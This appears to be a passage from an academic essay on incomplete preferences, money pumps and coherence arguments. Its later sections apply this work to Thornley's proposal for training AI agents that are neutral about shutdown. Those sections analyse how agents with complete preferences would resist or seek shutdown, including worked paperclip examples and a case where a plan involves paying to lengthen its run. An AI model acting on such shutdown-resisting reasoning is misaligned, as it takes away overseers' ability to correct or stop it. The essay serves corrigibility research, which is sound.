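Resolute choice means making a plan at the start and keeping to it at later choices. Gustafsson argues that it doesn't rescue cyclic preferences. If the coffee drinker plans to keep the one-lump cup, they must refuse three lumps at the last offer, although they prefer three. Choosing against their all-things-considered preference would be irrational. If they have to change their preferences to escape, there was something wrong with the original ones. If they bind themselves to the plan, they use an option that the original problem didn't include. And if they care about the plan for its own sake, Gustafsson asks why a past decision should still matter once the reasons for it are gone.

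An agent with gaps in its preferences needs only a milder form of resoluteness, which Gustafsson calls the Conservative Approach. The agent keeps to its plan unless it prefers to depart from it. Gustafsson grants that the argument for completeness would fail if rationality required this, but denies that it does. Suppose the collector planned to keep the egg and has now reached the fourth offer, the album for a dollar. They planned to refuse this offer only because they could have had the album for free. That chance has passed, so it gives them no reason to refuse now, and letting it influence them would be honoring a sunk cost.

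Gustafsson also rejects the idea that the collector could form a preference when the time comes. On his view, a gap is what someone would still have after comparing the options. If they must close it to avoid being exploited, it was irrational to have it.

Gustafsson may be right that nothing is wrong with accepting the fourth offer once the collector gets there, but that doesn't mean they will accept it. If they are certain they would refuse both the second and fourth offers, paying $1 at the start doesn't protect them from anything. Gustafsson replies that the argument for precaution doesn't depend on what the collector expects to do. But the argument then implies that they should pay to avoid a mistake they are sure they won't make, which is a reason to doubt one of its premises. The weakest premise may be that an irrational series of choices must contain an irrational choice.

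The precaution principle also seems to treat gaps like ties. If the collector were indifferent between the egg and the album, even a tiny risk of ending up with the album and a dollar less would make the album the better choice. This doesn't follow if there is a gap. Suppose the two functions from earlier represent the collector's preferences, with the egg scoring 3 on the first and 1 on the second, and the album scoring 1 and 3. A 99% chance of the egg and a 1% chance of the album with a dollar less scores almost 3 on the first function and just over 1 on the second. There is still a gap between this lottery and the album, so the small risk gives the collector no reason to take the album.

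Taking forgone options into account might be reasonable when preferences are incomplete. *Choices without preferences* (2025) gives a rational analysis of such preferences and applies it to behavior that psychologists usually consider anomalous, including honoring sunk costs and sticking with the status quo.

### The other axioms without completeness

Transitivity most easily shows why Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms use completeness. Suppose an agent weakly prefers A to B and B to C but doesn't weakly prefer A to C. If its preferences are complete, it must strictly prefer C to A, so its preferences form a cycle. Making one option slightly worse can turn any indifference in the cycle into a strict preference, and the coffee pump can then exploit the agent. But if the agent has a preferential gap between A and C, there is no cycle. Gustafsson had already recognized in *Money Pumps,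 Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* that the money-pump argument for transitivity fails if preferences may be incomplete.

Some of the arguments still work in a weaker form:

| Axiom | Still open to a pump | No longer open to one |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | A cycle of weak preferences with at least one strict preference in it | A ≻ B and B ≻ C, with a gap between A and C |
| Independence | A strict preference that reverses when both lotteries are mixed with the same third lottery | A strict preference that becomes a gap after such mixing |

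The pump for Independence applies to an agent that strictly prefers L to M but prefers a mixture of M and N to the same mixture of L and N. Suppose the agent holds the mixture with M and knows that, if M comes up, it can swap M for L. It would accept the swap, so it effectively holds the mixture with L, which it likes less. It therefore pays in advance to rule out the swap, although it could have kept the original mixture for free by declining later. Gustafsson gives a similar pump for Allais's pattern, and neither pump uses completeness.

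The argument for Continuity concerns agents that will pay to avoid any risk of disaster. It works without completeness if their strict preferences are transitive. But it doesn't apply to agents like the collector, who can strictly prefer one lottery to another and yet have a gap between them once we mix a tiny chance of nothing into the preferred one.

An agent with gaps may have other reasons to give up Independence. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of options, Independence conflicts with a plausible axiom called Negative Dominance. Under this axiom, if you strictly prefer one lottery to another, you must strictly prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Suppose a painting scores 1.5 on both of the collector's functions. The collector then has gaps between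 the painting and the egg and between the painting and the album. But a coin flip between the egg and the album scores 2 on both functions, so the collector strictly prefers the coin flip to the painting. They would pay to swap the painting for the coin flip, even though they know they won't prefer either prize to the painting.

### From rational people to trained machines

Gustafsson argues about what rationality requires, but coherence arguments are meant to predict what capable AI agents will do, so they need a different conclusion. *Money-Pump Arguments* even states that its argument against cyclic preferences isn't meant to show that they are likely to have bad effects. Developers have reason to care how often a weakness will lead to losses for their system, and they may have little reason to remove one that only a very unusual dealer could exploit.

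Thornley's reply to Gustafsson depends on this difference. A machine could let forgone options influence its choices even if it would be irrational for a person to do so. A program could store a list of the options it has turned down and refuse anything worse. Training might produce similar behavior, since the policy protects the agent from paying for what it could have kept and never requires it to act against a preference. Gustafsson's objection to binding oneself is also weaker here. In the book, binding yourself to a plan is an extra option that the dealer could make expensive, but a trained agent would have the policy before the dealer arrived.

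In *Advice for the Steady*, Thoma (2017) argues that we can justify the core of orthodox decision theory only to agents who want their dispositions to choose to be stable over time and across contexts, which may not include all people. Thornley's policy lacks this stability. A collector who gave up the egg for the album won't pay a dollar to get the egg back, but one who has always owned the album might pay a dollar for the same egg. If Thoma is right, an agent that doesn't mind such differences doesn't have this reason to become an expected-utility maximizer.

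An agent that has gaps in its preferences and follows Thornley's policy is a counterexample to the claim that avoiding exploitation means maximizing expected utility, at least for money pumps that target completeness. Bales rejects the argument that relies on this claim, but thinks we can still learn from its failure how to model advanced AI.

None of this shows that AI agents will have gaps in their preferences. To avoid dominated strategies, an agent needs either complete preferences or a memory of the options it has passed up, some foresight, and a policy that uses both. Complete preferences might be simpler to learn in training. Thornley accepts that if developers just tried to build the most powerful agent they could, they might well get something close to an expected-utility maximizer. But he denies that money pumps would push an agent that already had gaps to close them.

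## Would an agent with incomplete preferences come to act as if they were complete?

An agent with incomplete preferences can avoid money pumps by planning ahead and remembering which options it has turned down. But it might still end up acting as if its preferences were complete, either because it commits itself to a ranking or because its earlier choices restrict its later ones.

### A committee with vetoes

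Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, models an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee that makes a change only if no member objects. Suppose two people are sharing a pizza. One wants pepperoni and doesn't care about mushrooms, and the other wants mushrooms and doesn't care about pepperoni. They will swap a plain cheese pizza for one with either topping, and swap either of those for one with both. But between pepperoni and mushroom, they keep whichever they already have, because the person who would lose their topping vetoes the swap.

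Each committee member corresponds to a function in a set-of-utilities representation. Wentworth notes that any preferences without cycles over finitely many options can be represented by a committee. The smallest number of members needed is called the order dimension, which is two for the pizza. Unlike a set of functions, the committee also includes a rule for gaps, which is to keep what you have.

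Wentworth's main real-world example is a financial market. Markets are very hard to exploit, but he argues that in general no single utility function describes one. A market's behavior depends on how wealth is spread among the traders, which depends on their past trades. Traders will accept a deal that leaves none of them worse off, but they won't give each other wealth for nothing. So the market has no preference between two distributions of wealth and stays with the one it has.

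### Filling the gaps by contract

Wentworth later changed his mind, after the AI safety researcher Nate Soares argued that the members of such a committee would make agreements with each other. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, develop this argument with another pizza, which John and David have to share. Their utilities are:

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Sausage |
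|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **David** | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| **John** | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. So as a pair, they have no preference between anchovy and either of the other two.

Suppose they start with cheese and get three offers, one at a time, each equally likely to be mushroom, anchovy, pepperoni or sausage. They accept an offer only if both prefer it to what they have. There are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 equally likely series of offers, and the first row below shows how many end with each topping.

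| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep all their vetoes | 4 | 9 | 14 | 37 |
| Only John gives up a veto | 1 | 13 | 13 | 37 |
| Both give up a veto | 1 | 7 | 19 | 37 |
| John always does, David with probability 2/3 | 1 | 9 | 17 | 37 |

Under the contract, John stops vetoing swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David stops vetoing swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair then acts on a complete ranking: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. John's average utility rises from 207/64 to 214/64, but David's rises only to 208/64, because they end up with anchovy less often. If anchovy were worth 3.8 to David instead of 3, the contract would make him worse off.

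Randomizing fixes this. If John always gives up his veto and David gives up his with probability 2/3, they get anchovy exactly as often as before. The only change is that three of the 64 cases move from mushroom to pepperoni, which both prefer. Each person's average utility rises to 210/64, and both would gain under any utilities that rank pepperoni above mushroom.

The same method works whenever an agent prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. Wentworth and Lorell call such preferences strongly incomplete. The missing preference is a preferential gap, because it survives the improvement from A to B. The agent adds a preference for C over A with one probability and a preference for B over C with another. Raising the first probability makes C more likely and raising the second makes it less likely, so some combination leaves C as likely as before and moves probability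 from A to B. If the agent has no such gaps, we can treat every missing preference as a tie, and the agent has a utility function. On this argument, an agent has a reason to make further contracts as long as any gap remains.

The argument should apply to markets too. Wentworth and Lorell ask why, if a market has no single utility function, nobody has gotten rich by arranging the missing contracts and taking a share of the gains.

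They also list conditions that the argument depends on:

- John and David don't think ahead when they trade, although they do when they sign the contract. This combination makes more sense if a designer, evolution or a training process sets an agent's preferences in advance.
- A topping has no extra value as something to trade. If many vegetarians are offering sausage pizzas for mushroom ones, mushroom is worth having even to someone who dislikes it. The argument then has to use these trading values, which change with time and new information, so the contract has to be a policy that adapts to them.
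- They agree on how likely each offer is. If they don't, there may be no probabilities that both would accept, although bets or insurance might make up for this.
- Their bargaining doesn't break down.

### Would a single agent want the contract?

John and David each have a clear reason to sign. A single agent with the same gaps has a less clear reason. The contract never replaces mushroom with pepperoni in any of the 64 series, because the pair would already accept pepperoni whenever they had mushroom. When the contract changes the outcome, it replaces mushroom with anchovy, anchovy with pepperoni, or pepperoni with anchovy. The agent has a gap between the two toppings in each case, so the contract never gives it a pizza it prefers to the one it would otherwise have had.

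*Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson 2025) discusses two principles that conflict in such cases. Stochastic Dominance requires you to prefer one gamble to another if it gives you the same chances of outcomes you prefer. The contract does this, so the agent must prefer it. Statewise Maximality permits you not to rank a gamble lower if it is guaranteed not to give you a less preferred outcome. Keeping the vetoes meets this condition, so the agent need not prefer the contract. Francis and Gustafsson defend Stochastic Dominance. Anyone who represents the agent by a set of expected utilities must agree with them here, because the contract raises the expected value of both functions.

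### Thornley's reply

Thornley objects that the contract helps only because John and David follow a short-sighted veto rule. Suppose they have mushroom and know they can swap it for anchovy, then swap the anchovy for pepperoni. John vetoes the first swap, so they keep mushroom when they could have had pepperoni.

Thornley proposes the Caprice Rule. The agent rules out a series of trades if another available series is at least as good on all the agent's utility functions and better on at least one, then picks arbitrarily from the rest. Here the rule excludes keeping the mushroom and allows the agent to finish with either anchovy or pepperoni. The agent avoids the dominated strategy without any contract, and its preferences remain incomplete. If mushroom and anchovy were the only options, it could still take either.

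Wentworth answers that real agents rarely know what offers are coming. Thornley replies that an agent can treat an uncertain future as a lottery. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a later pepperoni offer, and the agent would accept it with probability p. Taking the anchovy now then gives a 0.5p chance of pepperoni and anchovy otherwise, and the agent can compare this lottery with mushroom.

Thornley concludes that missed gains put little pressure on an agent to change its own preferences, because an agent that thinks ahead can follow the Caprice Rule and one that doesn't will never learn what it missed. The remaining case is a farsighted designer choosing preferences for a short-sighted agent, and even then completing the preferences may not help.

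Suppose the collector will face one of two situations, each with probability 0.5. In one, taking the egg is a mistake, because the album would have led to an offer of the egg and a dollar. In the other, taking the album is a mistake, because the egg would have led to the album and a dollar. A collector who takes the egg with probability p makes a mistake with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5, whatever p is. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, a fixed preference for the item less likely to be a mistake reduces the risk to 0.4. To reduce it further, the designer has to make the collector think ahead, and a collector who thinks ahead can follow the Caprice Rule.

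However, applying the Caprice Rule to whole plans in the example with 64 series excludes keeping every veto, because the randomized contract is better on both utility functions. An agent that thinks ahead would therefore adopt this contract or another undominated plan. The disagreement is then whether following such a plan amounts to having complete preferences.

### Petersen's rule

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) develops a choice rule for agents with incomplete preferences and proves how well it performs. The rule extends Strong Maximality, which Bradley (2015) proposed for single choices. Under Strong Maximality, the agent discards every option to which it strictly prefers another, then discards any remaining option that it considers exactly as good as a discarded one, and repeats this until it can discard no more. If preferences are transitive, the first round is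 enough.

Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies this to plans. At each point, the agent may follow a plan if:

1. the plan passes Strong Maximality among the plans still open to it; and
2. no other such plan was better at an earlier point.

The first condition makes the agent look ahead. The second works like Thornley's policy, under which the agent never chooses an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. The rule never requires the agent to choose against a preference.

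Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. He proves that an agent that knows what each choice leads to can reach all the outcomes that Strong Maximality allowed at the start, and no others. It can safely reconsider at every step, because a plan that is acceptable now remains acceptable later. Plans also remain acceptable under uncertainty if the agent's preferences are stable and the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. The agent doesn't need the last assumption if it uses a version of backward induction with Petersen's rule.

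These proofs don't even require transitive preferences. It is enough that no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one.

### Do past choices use up the gaps?

Petersen then considers whether the second condition gradually forces the agent to act as though its preferences were complete, which he calls trammelling. He argues that trammelling doesn't occur if the agent knows its future options, or at least has probabilities for them. For example, a mule that can't rank hay against water might set off toward the hay. We can then predict where it will end up, but it could equally well have set off toward the water. This part of the case is a conceptual argument, not a theorem.

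Petersen's formal results concern agents that face unforeseen choices in settings without chance events. If the new choices involve only outcomes that were already available, the agent remains as free to choose between them as before. But new outcomes can restrict its choices. For example, a collector who gave up the egg for the album must always refuse a surprise offer to buy the egg back for a dollar, as under Thornley's policy, even though they have a preferential gap between keeping the album and buying back the egg.

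Petersen shows that this effect has a limit when preferences are transitive and the options fall into blocks, with every pair comparable within a block. The agent can still choose the best option from any block, however many choices it has made. For example, an agent that never compares job offers with different amounts of leave can always take either the best one-week offer or the best two-week offer, if both are available. The result doesn't cover the collector, whose options don't divide into such blocks.

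Wentworth was not persuaded. He thinks the agent picks a plan at the start and from then on acts as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan, so all the trammelling happens at once. Petersen replies that these complete preferences would make wrong predictions about other choices. Suppose the collector takes the album when the alternatives are the egg and the egg with a dollar. Indifference between the album and the egg with a dollar could explain this choice. But then the collector should always prefer the album with a dollar to the egg with a dollar, when they might actually take either.

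### The supporting line

Suppose two utility functions, u and v, represent an agent's preferences. Each plan corresponds to a pair (x, y), where x is the expected value of u and y is the expected value of v. If the agent can randomize between plans, the set of available pairs is convex. Every undominated plan then maximizes some weighted sum of x and y among the available plans, with nonnegative weights that are not both zero.

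To prove this, let (p, q) be the pair for the undominated plan, and draw the available pairs on a graph with u running to the right and v running up. Every available point to the right of (p, q) must be lower, because otherwise it would dominate (p, q). Consider two kinds of point:

- For a point (x, y) to the right, let r = (q − y)/(x − p). This is how much v the agent loses for each unit of u it gains by moving there.
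- For a point (x′, y′) to the left and higher up, let l = (y′ − q)/(p − x′). This is how much v the agent gains for each unit of u it gives up.

No l can be greater than any r. Suppose we mix the left-hand and right-hand points with weights in the ratio (x − p) to (p − x′). The mixture has an expected u of p, and its expected v is q plus a positive multiple of l − r. If l were greater than r, the mixture would have the same expected u as our plan and a higher expected v, so it would dominate our plan.

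So we can choose a number k, at least zero, that is no smaller than any l and no larger than any r. Draw the line through (p, q) that falls by k for every unit to the right. Every available point lies on or below this line, so

ku + v is at least as high at (p, q) as at any other available point.

If no points lie to the right and the values of l have no upper limit, the line is vertical, and the plan maximizes u alone.

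The complete class theorem uses the same idea, with states of the world in place of utility functions. Here we also assume that the agent values a lottery by its expected value on each function, an assumption that *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* gives some reason to question.

### The weights can change

The proof gives a value of k for one set of available plans. Another set may require a different value. Take the collector's two functions again, with the egg at 3 and 1 and the album at 1 and 3, and suppose an extra dollar adds 0.1 to both scores. The collector makes two choices on separate occasions:

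| Available | Chosen | Condition on k |
|---|---|---|
| Egg, or album and $1 | Egg | 3k + 1 ≥ 1.1k + 3.1, so k is at least 1.11 |
| Album, or egg and $1 | Album | k + 3 ≥ 3.1k + 1.1, so k is at most 0.90 |

Neither choice is dominated, and each maximizes some weighted sum, but no single k fits both. No utility function that increases with money fits both either, because the egg would have to be worth at least as much as the album with a dollar, and the album at least as much as the egg with a dollar.

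An observer who sees only one series of choices may easily miss this. *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (2025) proves a related result about an agent whose information is hidden from the observer. Any series of actions could have come from an expected-utility maximizer with some initial beliefs and some flow of information, unless a rule for changing those actions would have done better whatever the facts were. An expected-utility explanation of an agent's actions is therefore weak evidence that its preferences are complete.

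### What would favor completion?

The more the agent decides in a single plan, the less freely it can change weights. Suppose the collector knows in advance that a coin flip will determine which of the two choices they face. Planning to take the plain egg in one case and the plain album in the other gives an expected 2 on both functions. Planning to take the object with the dollar in each case gives 2.1 on both. The first plan is therefore dominated, even though each of its choices was fine on its own.

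An undominated plan that covers many possible choices maximizes ku + v for a single value of k. The plan must use this k in every choice that has some chance of arising, because departing from it in any of them would lower the total. So if an agent plans its whole future at the start, it will act as though its preferences were complete, as Wentworth says. Petersen is also right that the agent's initial preferences didn't determine k, and another agent with the same preferences could settle on a different value.

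The same pressure applies to preferences in separate blocks. Suppose a coin flip decides which choice an agent faces. On heads, it chooses between one week of leave with no bonus and two weeks with $1,000. On tails, it chooses between two weeks with no bonus and one week with $1,000. If it plans to turn down the bonus either way, it has a 50% chance of each amount of leave. Planning to take the bonus either way would give it the same chances and an extra $1,000. An agent that handles each task separately, or often meets options it didn't foresee, faces much less of this pressure.

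A single utility function may also make planning easier to compute. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, explains that agents that depart from expected utility may have to give up dynamic programming to avoid dominated plans. Dynamic programming uses backward induction to solve a long problem one step at a time. An agent with one utility function can store a single number for each situation it might reach, but an agent with two may have to store many undominated pairs of numbers and track which pair it is aiming for. Jaffray also proposes manageable ways to implement resolute choice, however, so the extra computation may be modest.

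An agent that can modify itself might also fill its own preference gaps. An agent that prefers A to B has a reason to protect that preference, because losing it might lead the agent to choose B. Thornley accepts that agents don't seem to have the same reason to protect a gap. If the agent came to prefer the egg to the album, it would choose the egg, but it doesn't currently prefer the album. So it might fill the gap for a small benefit, such as faster planning. Tim L. Williamson argues that agents will often want to keep their gaps, because filling one would change their choices between other options in ways they now disprefer. Thornley was not convinced by a short version of this argument, and has suggested training agents to value keeping their preferences as they are.

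Training on a single scalar reward could remove gaps without any decision by the agent. The reward assigns a number to every outcome, so it ranks them all. Suppose the egg earns 3 and the album earns 2.9. An agent that takes each half the time averages 2.95, and training will push it toward always taking the egg. If both earn 3, training doesn't favor either, but once a dollar adds 0.1 to one of them, training favors that one. This sensitivity to a small improvement is characteristic of indifference rather than a preferential gap. Developers who want an agent to keep a gap would need a training signal that doesn't reward it for choosing one option over the other, even after a small improvement to either.

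## Can an agent be trained to have preferences in separate blocks?

An agent with a preferential gap between running for a short time and a long time would have no preference about when people shut it down. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training AI agents to have such gaps. He is responding to a theorem he published in 2024, which suggests that agents with complete preferences will rarely be neutral about shutdown.

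### Why complete preferences make neutrality rare

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the theorem. An agent can leave its shutdown button alone, make it less likely that anyone presses it, or make it more likely. Let U be the lottery the agent expects if nobody presses the button, and P the lottery it expects if someone does. The theorem assumes that:

- which of two options the agent prefers doesn't depend on what else is available;
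- its preferences are transitive;
- it prefers a higher chance of the better of two lotteries;
- moving probability between lotteries makes no difference to it if it is indifferent between them;
- it uses backward induction to predict its later choices;
- it doesn't care what it does to the button, only what follows.

If such an agent prefers U to P, it will reliably try to prevent people from pressing the button, and if it prefers P to U, it will reliably try to get the button pressed. For example, suppose the agent prefers U, and the chance of a press is 50% if it leaves the button alone and 10% if it interferes. Interfering raises its chance of getting the lottery it prefers from 50% to 90%.

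The agent leaves the button alone only if it has no preference between U and P. If its preferences are complete, this means it is indifferent, so any small improvement to either lottery makes the agent prefer that one. Suppose an agent that wants paperclips is indifferent between making three in a short run and five in a long one. It would try to stay on if it could make six in the long run, and try to shut down if it could make four in the short run. Developers would have to keep the two lotteries exactly balanced in every situation. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, point out that this result and a similar one by Soares and colleagues from 2015 both assume completeness.

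Thorstad questions how relevant the theorem is to dangerous situations. If people ask an agent to shut down, the request is evidence that carrying on would have bad results, so the agent may come to prefer P. An agent that respects human preferences will also care whether it defied a request, which violates the last assumption. The theorem therefore implies shutdown resistance only if the agent cares little about what people want or isn't moved by their warnings. Thornley intends his proposal for such cases, where developers have tried and failed to align an agent or make it averse to resisting shutdown.

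### A block for each length

The proposal drops the requirement that an agent's preferences be complete. A trajectory is the whole sequence of an agent's states and actions until shutdown. An agent satisfies Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST, if it has preferences between many pairs of same-length trajectories and none between trajectories of different lengths.

Each length is then a separate block. An agent that wants paperclips prefers making five to making four over the same length of time. But it has no preference between making one paperclip in a short trajectory and a million in a long one. Improving either trajectory wouldn't create a preference between them, so developers don't need to balance the two.

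Thornley and colleagues define preference by behavior. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and lacks a preference between them if it would choose at random. Developers can therefore train and measure POST whatever is going on inside the agent.

But POST doesn't determine what an agent will do in the real world, where it can rarely be sure how long it will run. Its options are lotteries over trajectories, and resisting shutdown changes the probability of each length. As we saw for job offers with one or two weeks of leave, transitivity and Independence leave lotteries unranked when the lotteries give the blocks different probabilities. An agent whose preferences met only these conditions might resist shutdown at random. To be safe, it also needs a preference against giving something up to change how long it runs.

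### From POST to Neutrality

Thornley calls two lotteries same-length if they give positive probability to exactly the same lengths, even if the probabilities differ. For example, an option with a 99% chance of early shutdown and one with a 1% chance are same-length if the same lengths are possible under both.

The derivation first extends POST to lotteries, so that the agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries. If two lotteries have no lengths in common, the Negative Dominance axiom implies that the agent has no preference between them, because it doesn't prefer any possible outcome of either lottery to any possible outcome of the other.

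If they have only some lengths in common, the argument is that preferences between them would lead to a cycle. We might expect an agent to prefer an option that is likely to give it something better and certain not to give it anything it disprefers. Suppose there are three equally likely states of the world, and a two-thirds chance counts as likely:

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
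| A | $3, short | $3, short | $3, short |
| B | $2, short | $2, short | $5, long |
| C | $1, short | $4, long | $4, long |
| D | $3, long | $3, long | $3, long |
| E | $5, short | $2, long | $2, long |
| F | $4, short | $4, short | $1, long |

A beats B in the first two states, and the agent can't compare them in the third. In the same way, B beats C, C beats D, D beats E, E beats F, and F beats A. To avoid this cycle, the agent must give up the rule. Thornley argues that any remaining preferences between such lotteries would be arbitrary, since the agent would lack preferences in the cases where they are best supported. Requiring a probability higher than two-thirds doesn't help, because lotteries with more states can then form a longer cycle.

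Next, he argues that a competent agent will only face same-length lotteries. If it gave some length zero probability, no evidence could raise that probability, and the agent would bet everything it had against that length for no gain. So a competent agent always gives every length a nonzero probability, whether or not it resists shutdown.

The last step uses Thornley's claim that an agent with no preference between any of the possible outcomes will prefer not to pay to change their probabilities. Suppose an ice cream shop chooses your flavor by spinning a wheel, you have no preference between any of the flavors, and the server offers to make one of them more likely for a dollar. If you would happily spin the wheel when you could have picked a flavor yourself, it would be strange to pay the server to bias it. Training should also favor this behavior. A user won't mind if an agent picks at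 random between two identical cups of coffee, but will mind if it spends money to get the cup on the right.

Together these steps imply Neutrality. Given two same-length lotteries, X and Y, suppose that:

1. for every possible length, the agent weakly prefers X to Y conditional on that length; and
2. for at least one length, it strictly prefers X.

Then it always chooses X over Y. In Thornley's main example, an agent that cares only about paperclips learns that people want to shut it down. It would give up one paperclip by resisting, but would be much more likely to run for longer.

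| | Chance of short run | Paperclips if short | Chance of long run | Paperclips if long | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% | 1 | 10% | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% | 0 | 90% | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximized expected paperclips would resist shutdown, but a neutral agent allows it, because allowing it yields one more paperclip than resisting would, however long the agent ends up running.

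Gaps in an agent's preferences do not guarantee that it follows the ice cream principle. Suppose the collector faces a coin flip between the egg and the album, and can pay a dollar to raise the chance of the egg to 99%. If a dollar is worth 0.1 on both of the collector's functions, the coin flip scores 2 on each, while paying scores 2.88 on one and 0.92 on the other. An agent that those functions represent has no preference between paying and not paying, but the principle requires it to refuse to pay. Neutrality is therefore an extra pattern of preference that developers would have to train or hope for.

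### When resisting costs nothing

Neutrality rules out resisting shutdown only if, for every way of resisting, there is a way of allowing shutdown that is at least as good for every trajectory length and better for at least one. Thornley thinks this is almost always true, since resisting takes time, energy and computing power that the agent could use for its goals. The agent must also never choose an option when it prefers another available one, however many options there are.

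He discusses several exceptions. An agent might build a paperclip factory on top of its shutdown button because that is the best site, but such accidents would be harmless if there were several separate ways to shut it down. The agent might also build new agents that resist shutdown. He replies that exact copies would share its neutrality, and that making capable agents without that neutrality would probably require a new training process, which people could watch for.

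The case is harder when surviving is evidence of the agent's own power. Suppose, in the paperclip example, that an agent that resists and survives expects to make 10 paperclips. Allowing shutdown is still better in a short run, by 1 to 0, but resisting is now better in a long run, by 10 to 3, so neutrality doesn't settle the choice. Thornley replies that surviving after hardly any resistance would be even stronger evidence of power. The agent would therefore prefer to resist very little, which would barely change its chance of survival.

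### Adding up the lengths

Neutrality also does not settle many ordinary choices. Suppose an agent that makes money for its user can take $1 now or invest it for a return of $3 later. Either way, there is a 1% chance of shutdown before the investment pays off. Taking the dollar is better if the run is short and investing is better if it is long, so the agent needs some way to weigh short runs against long ones.

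Thornley supplies one in a stronger condition called Neutrality+. Assume that the agent's preferences between lotteries over trajectories of any single length satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Then each length i has its own utility function uᵢ. Write Xᵢ for the lottery X conditional on length i. Neutrality+ says that if X and Y give positive probability to the same finite set of lengths, and

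Σ uᵢ(Xᵢ) > Σ uᵢ(Yᵢ), where both sums run over those lengths,

then the agent always chooses X over Y. The probabilities of the lengths don't appear anywhere in the sums. If a dollar counts equally in each length, investing scores 0 + 3 and taking the dollar scores 1 + 1, so the agent invests.

POST leaves the weights between lengths open, because each block's utility function has its own unit. A condition called the Ramsey Yardstick fixes these units. It says that the difference in utility between two short lotteries equals the difference between two long ones exactly when the agent is indifferent between these options:

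- a coin flip between the better short lottery and the worse long one;
- a coin flip between the worse short lottery and the better long one.

Developers can choose the weights by training the agent to be indifferent between certain options. Suppose they want a dollar to count equally in short and long runs. They give the agent two options, each with a 50% chance of a short run and a 50% chance of a long run. One option adds a dollar to the short run, and the other adds a dollar to the long run. They train the agent to choose between these at random, but to reliably choose either option once it is improved, so that its lack of preference is indifference and not a gap. Joining the two blocks of job offers took two indifferences, one for the zero points and one for the units. Here one is enough, because both options give each length the same probability, so the zero points cancel.

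If the agent's preferences also satisfy transitivity and a weak form of Independence, the weights extend to other lotteries. Under this form of Independence, if each length is as likely under X as under Y, the agent is indifferent between X and Y exactly when it is indifferent after mixing both with any third lottery.

Taken literally, this weak form of Independence conflicts with Neutrality+. Suppose s1 and s0 are short trajectories worth 1 and 0, l1 and l0 are long trajectories worth 1 and 0, and the two lengths have equal weight. The agent is indifferent between ½s1 + ½l0 and ½s0 + ½l1, so Independence requires it to stay indifferent when each is mixed equally with l0. But the first mixture then has an expected value of 1 given a short trajectory and 0 given a long one, for a sum of 1, while the second has 0 and 1/3, for a sum of 1/3. Neutrality+ therefore makes the agent prefer the first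 mixture. Thornley's proofs need the condition only when the third lottery has no lengths in common with the other two, or gives each length the same probability as they do. No conflict arises in those cases, so a narrower condition would be enough for the proofs.

Neutrality+ therefore gives us a sum across blocks. The sum is an additive representation whose attributes are the lengths, and the entry for each length is what the agent gets if its run lasts that long. It ranks lotteries that share a set of lengths but leaves sure trajectories of different lengths unranked. Thornley notes that the agent's preferences are complete among same-length lotteries. If he is right that competent agents face no other kind, a developer watching the agent would never see the gaps in its preferences that made it neutral. The sum isn't an expected utility, because expected utility would weight each length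 by its probability under the option being evaluated.

The trained weights act like fixed probabilities instead. If developers think early shutdown has a 1% chance, they can train the agent so that $99 more in a short run counts the same as $1 more in a long one. But the weights don't change when the real chances do, so if early shutdown became 99% likely whatever the agent did, the agent would still invest the dollar and probably lose it. Thornley makes a similar objection to Armstrong's older proposal, which adds a correction to an agent's utility function so that the agent acts as though nobody will ever shut it down.

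### The conflict with Independence

When we considered blocks of job offers, we saw that judging lotteries by their parts within each block conflicts with Independence and transitivity. Thornley acknowledges in a footnote that neutral agents violate Independence. The violation can be severe. Suppose an agent learns the result of a coin toss and can then pay 1 unit of value to change how long it is likely to run:

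| | Leave the length alone | Pay to change it |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 90% short, worth 1; 10% long, worth 101 | 10% short, worth 0; 90% long, worth 100 |
| **Tails** | 10% short, worth 101; 90% long, worth 1 | 90% short, worth 100; 10% long, worth 0 |

After either result, leaving the length alone is better by 1 in a short run and by 1 in a long run. A neutral agent therefore never pays. But suppose it compares complete plans before the toss:

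| Plan | Chance of a long run | Average value if short | Average value if long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never pay | 50% | 11 | 11 |
| Pay only after heads | 90% | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| Pay only after tails | 10% | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| Always pay | 50% | 90 | 90 |

For example, an agent that never pays has a 45% chance of a short run worth 1 and a 5% chance of a short run worth 101, so its short runs are worth 11 on average. Before the toss, a neutral agent prefers always paying to never paying. Independence would require the reverse, since never paying is better after each result.

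Always paying and never paying both give a 50% chance of each length, so disregard for the probabilities of lengths can't explain this preference for the paying plan. Always paying is also much better at each length. If the agent decides only after the toss, it will follow a strategy that is dominated by its own standards, getting 11 when it could have had 90, with no difference in how long it expects to run.

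Keeping to a plan would prevent the loss, but the plan includes resisting shutdown. After heads, the agent would pay to raise its chance of a long run from 10% to 90%, and after tails it would pay to be shut down sooner. If it couldn't shorten its run, its best plan would be to pay only after heads, which makes a long run more likely overall.

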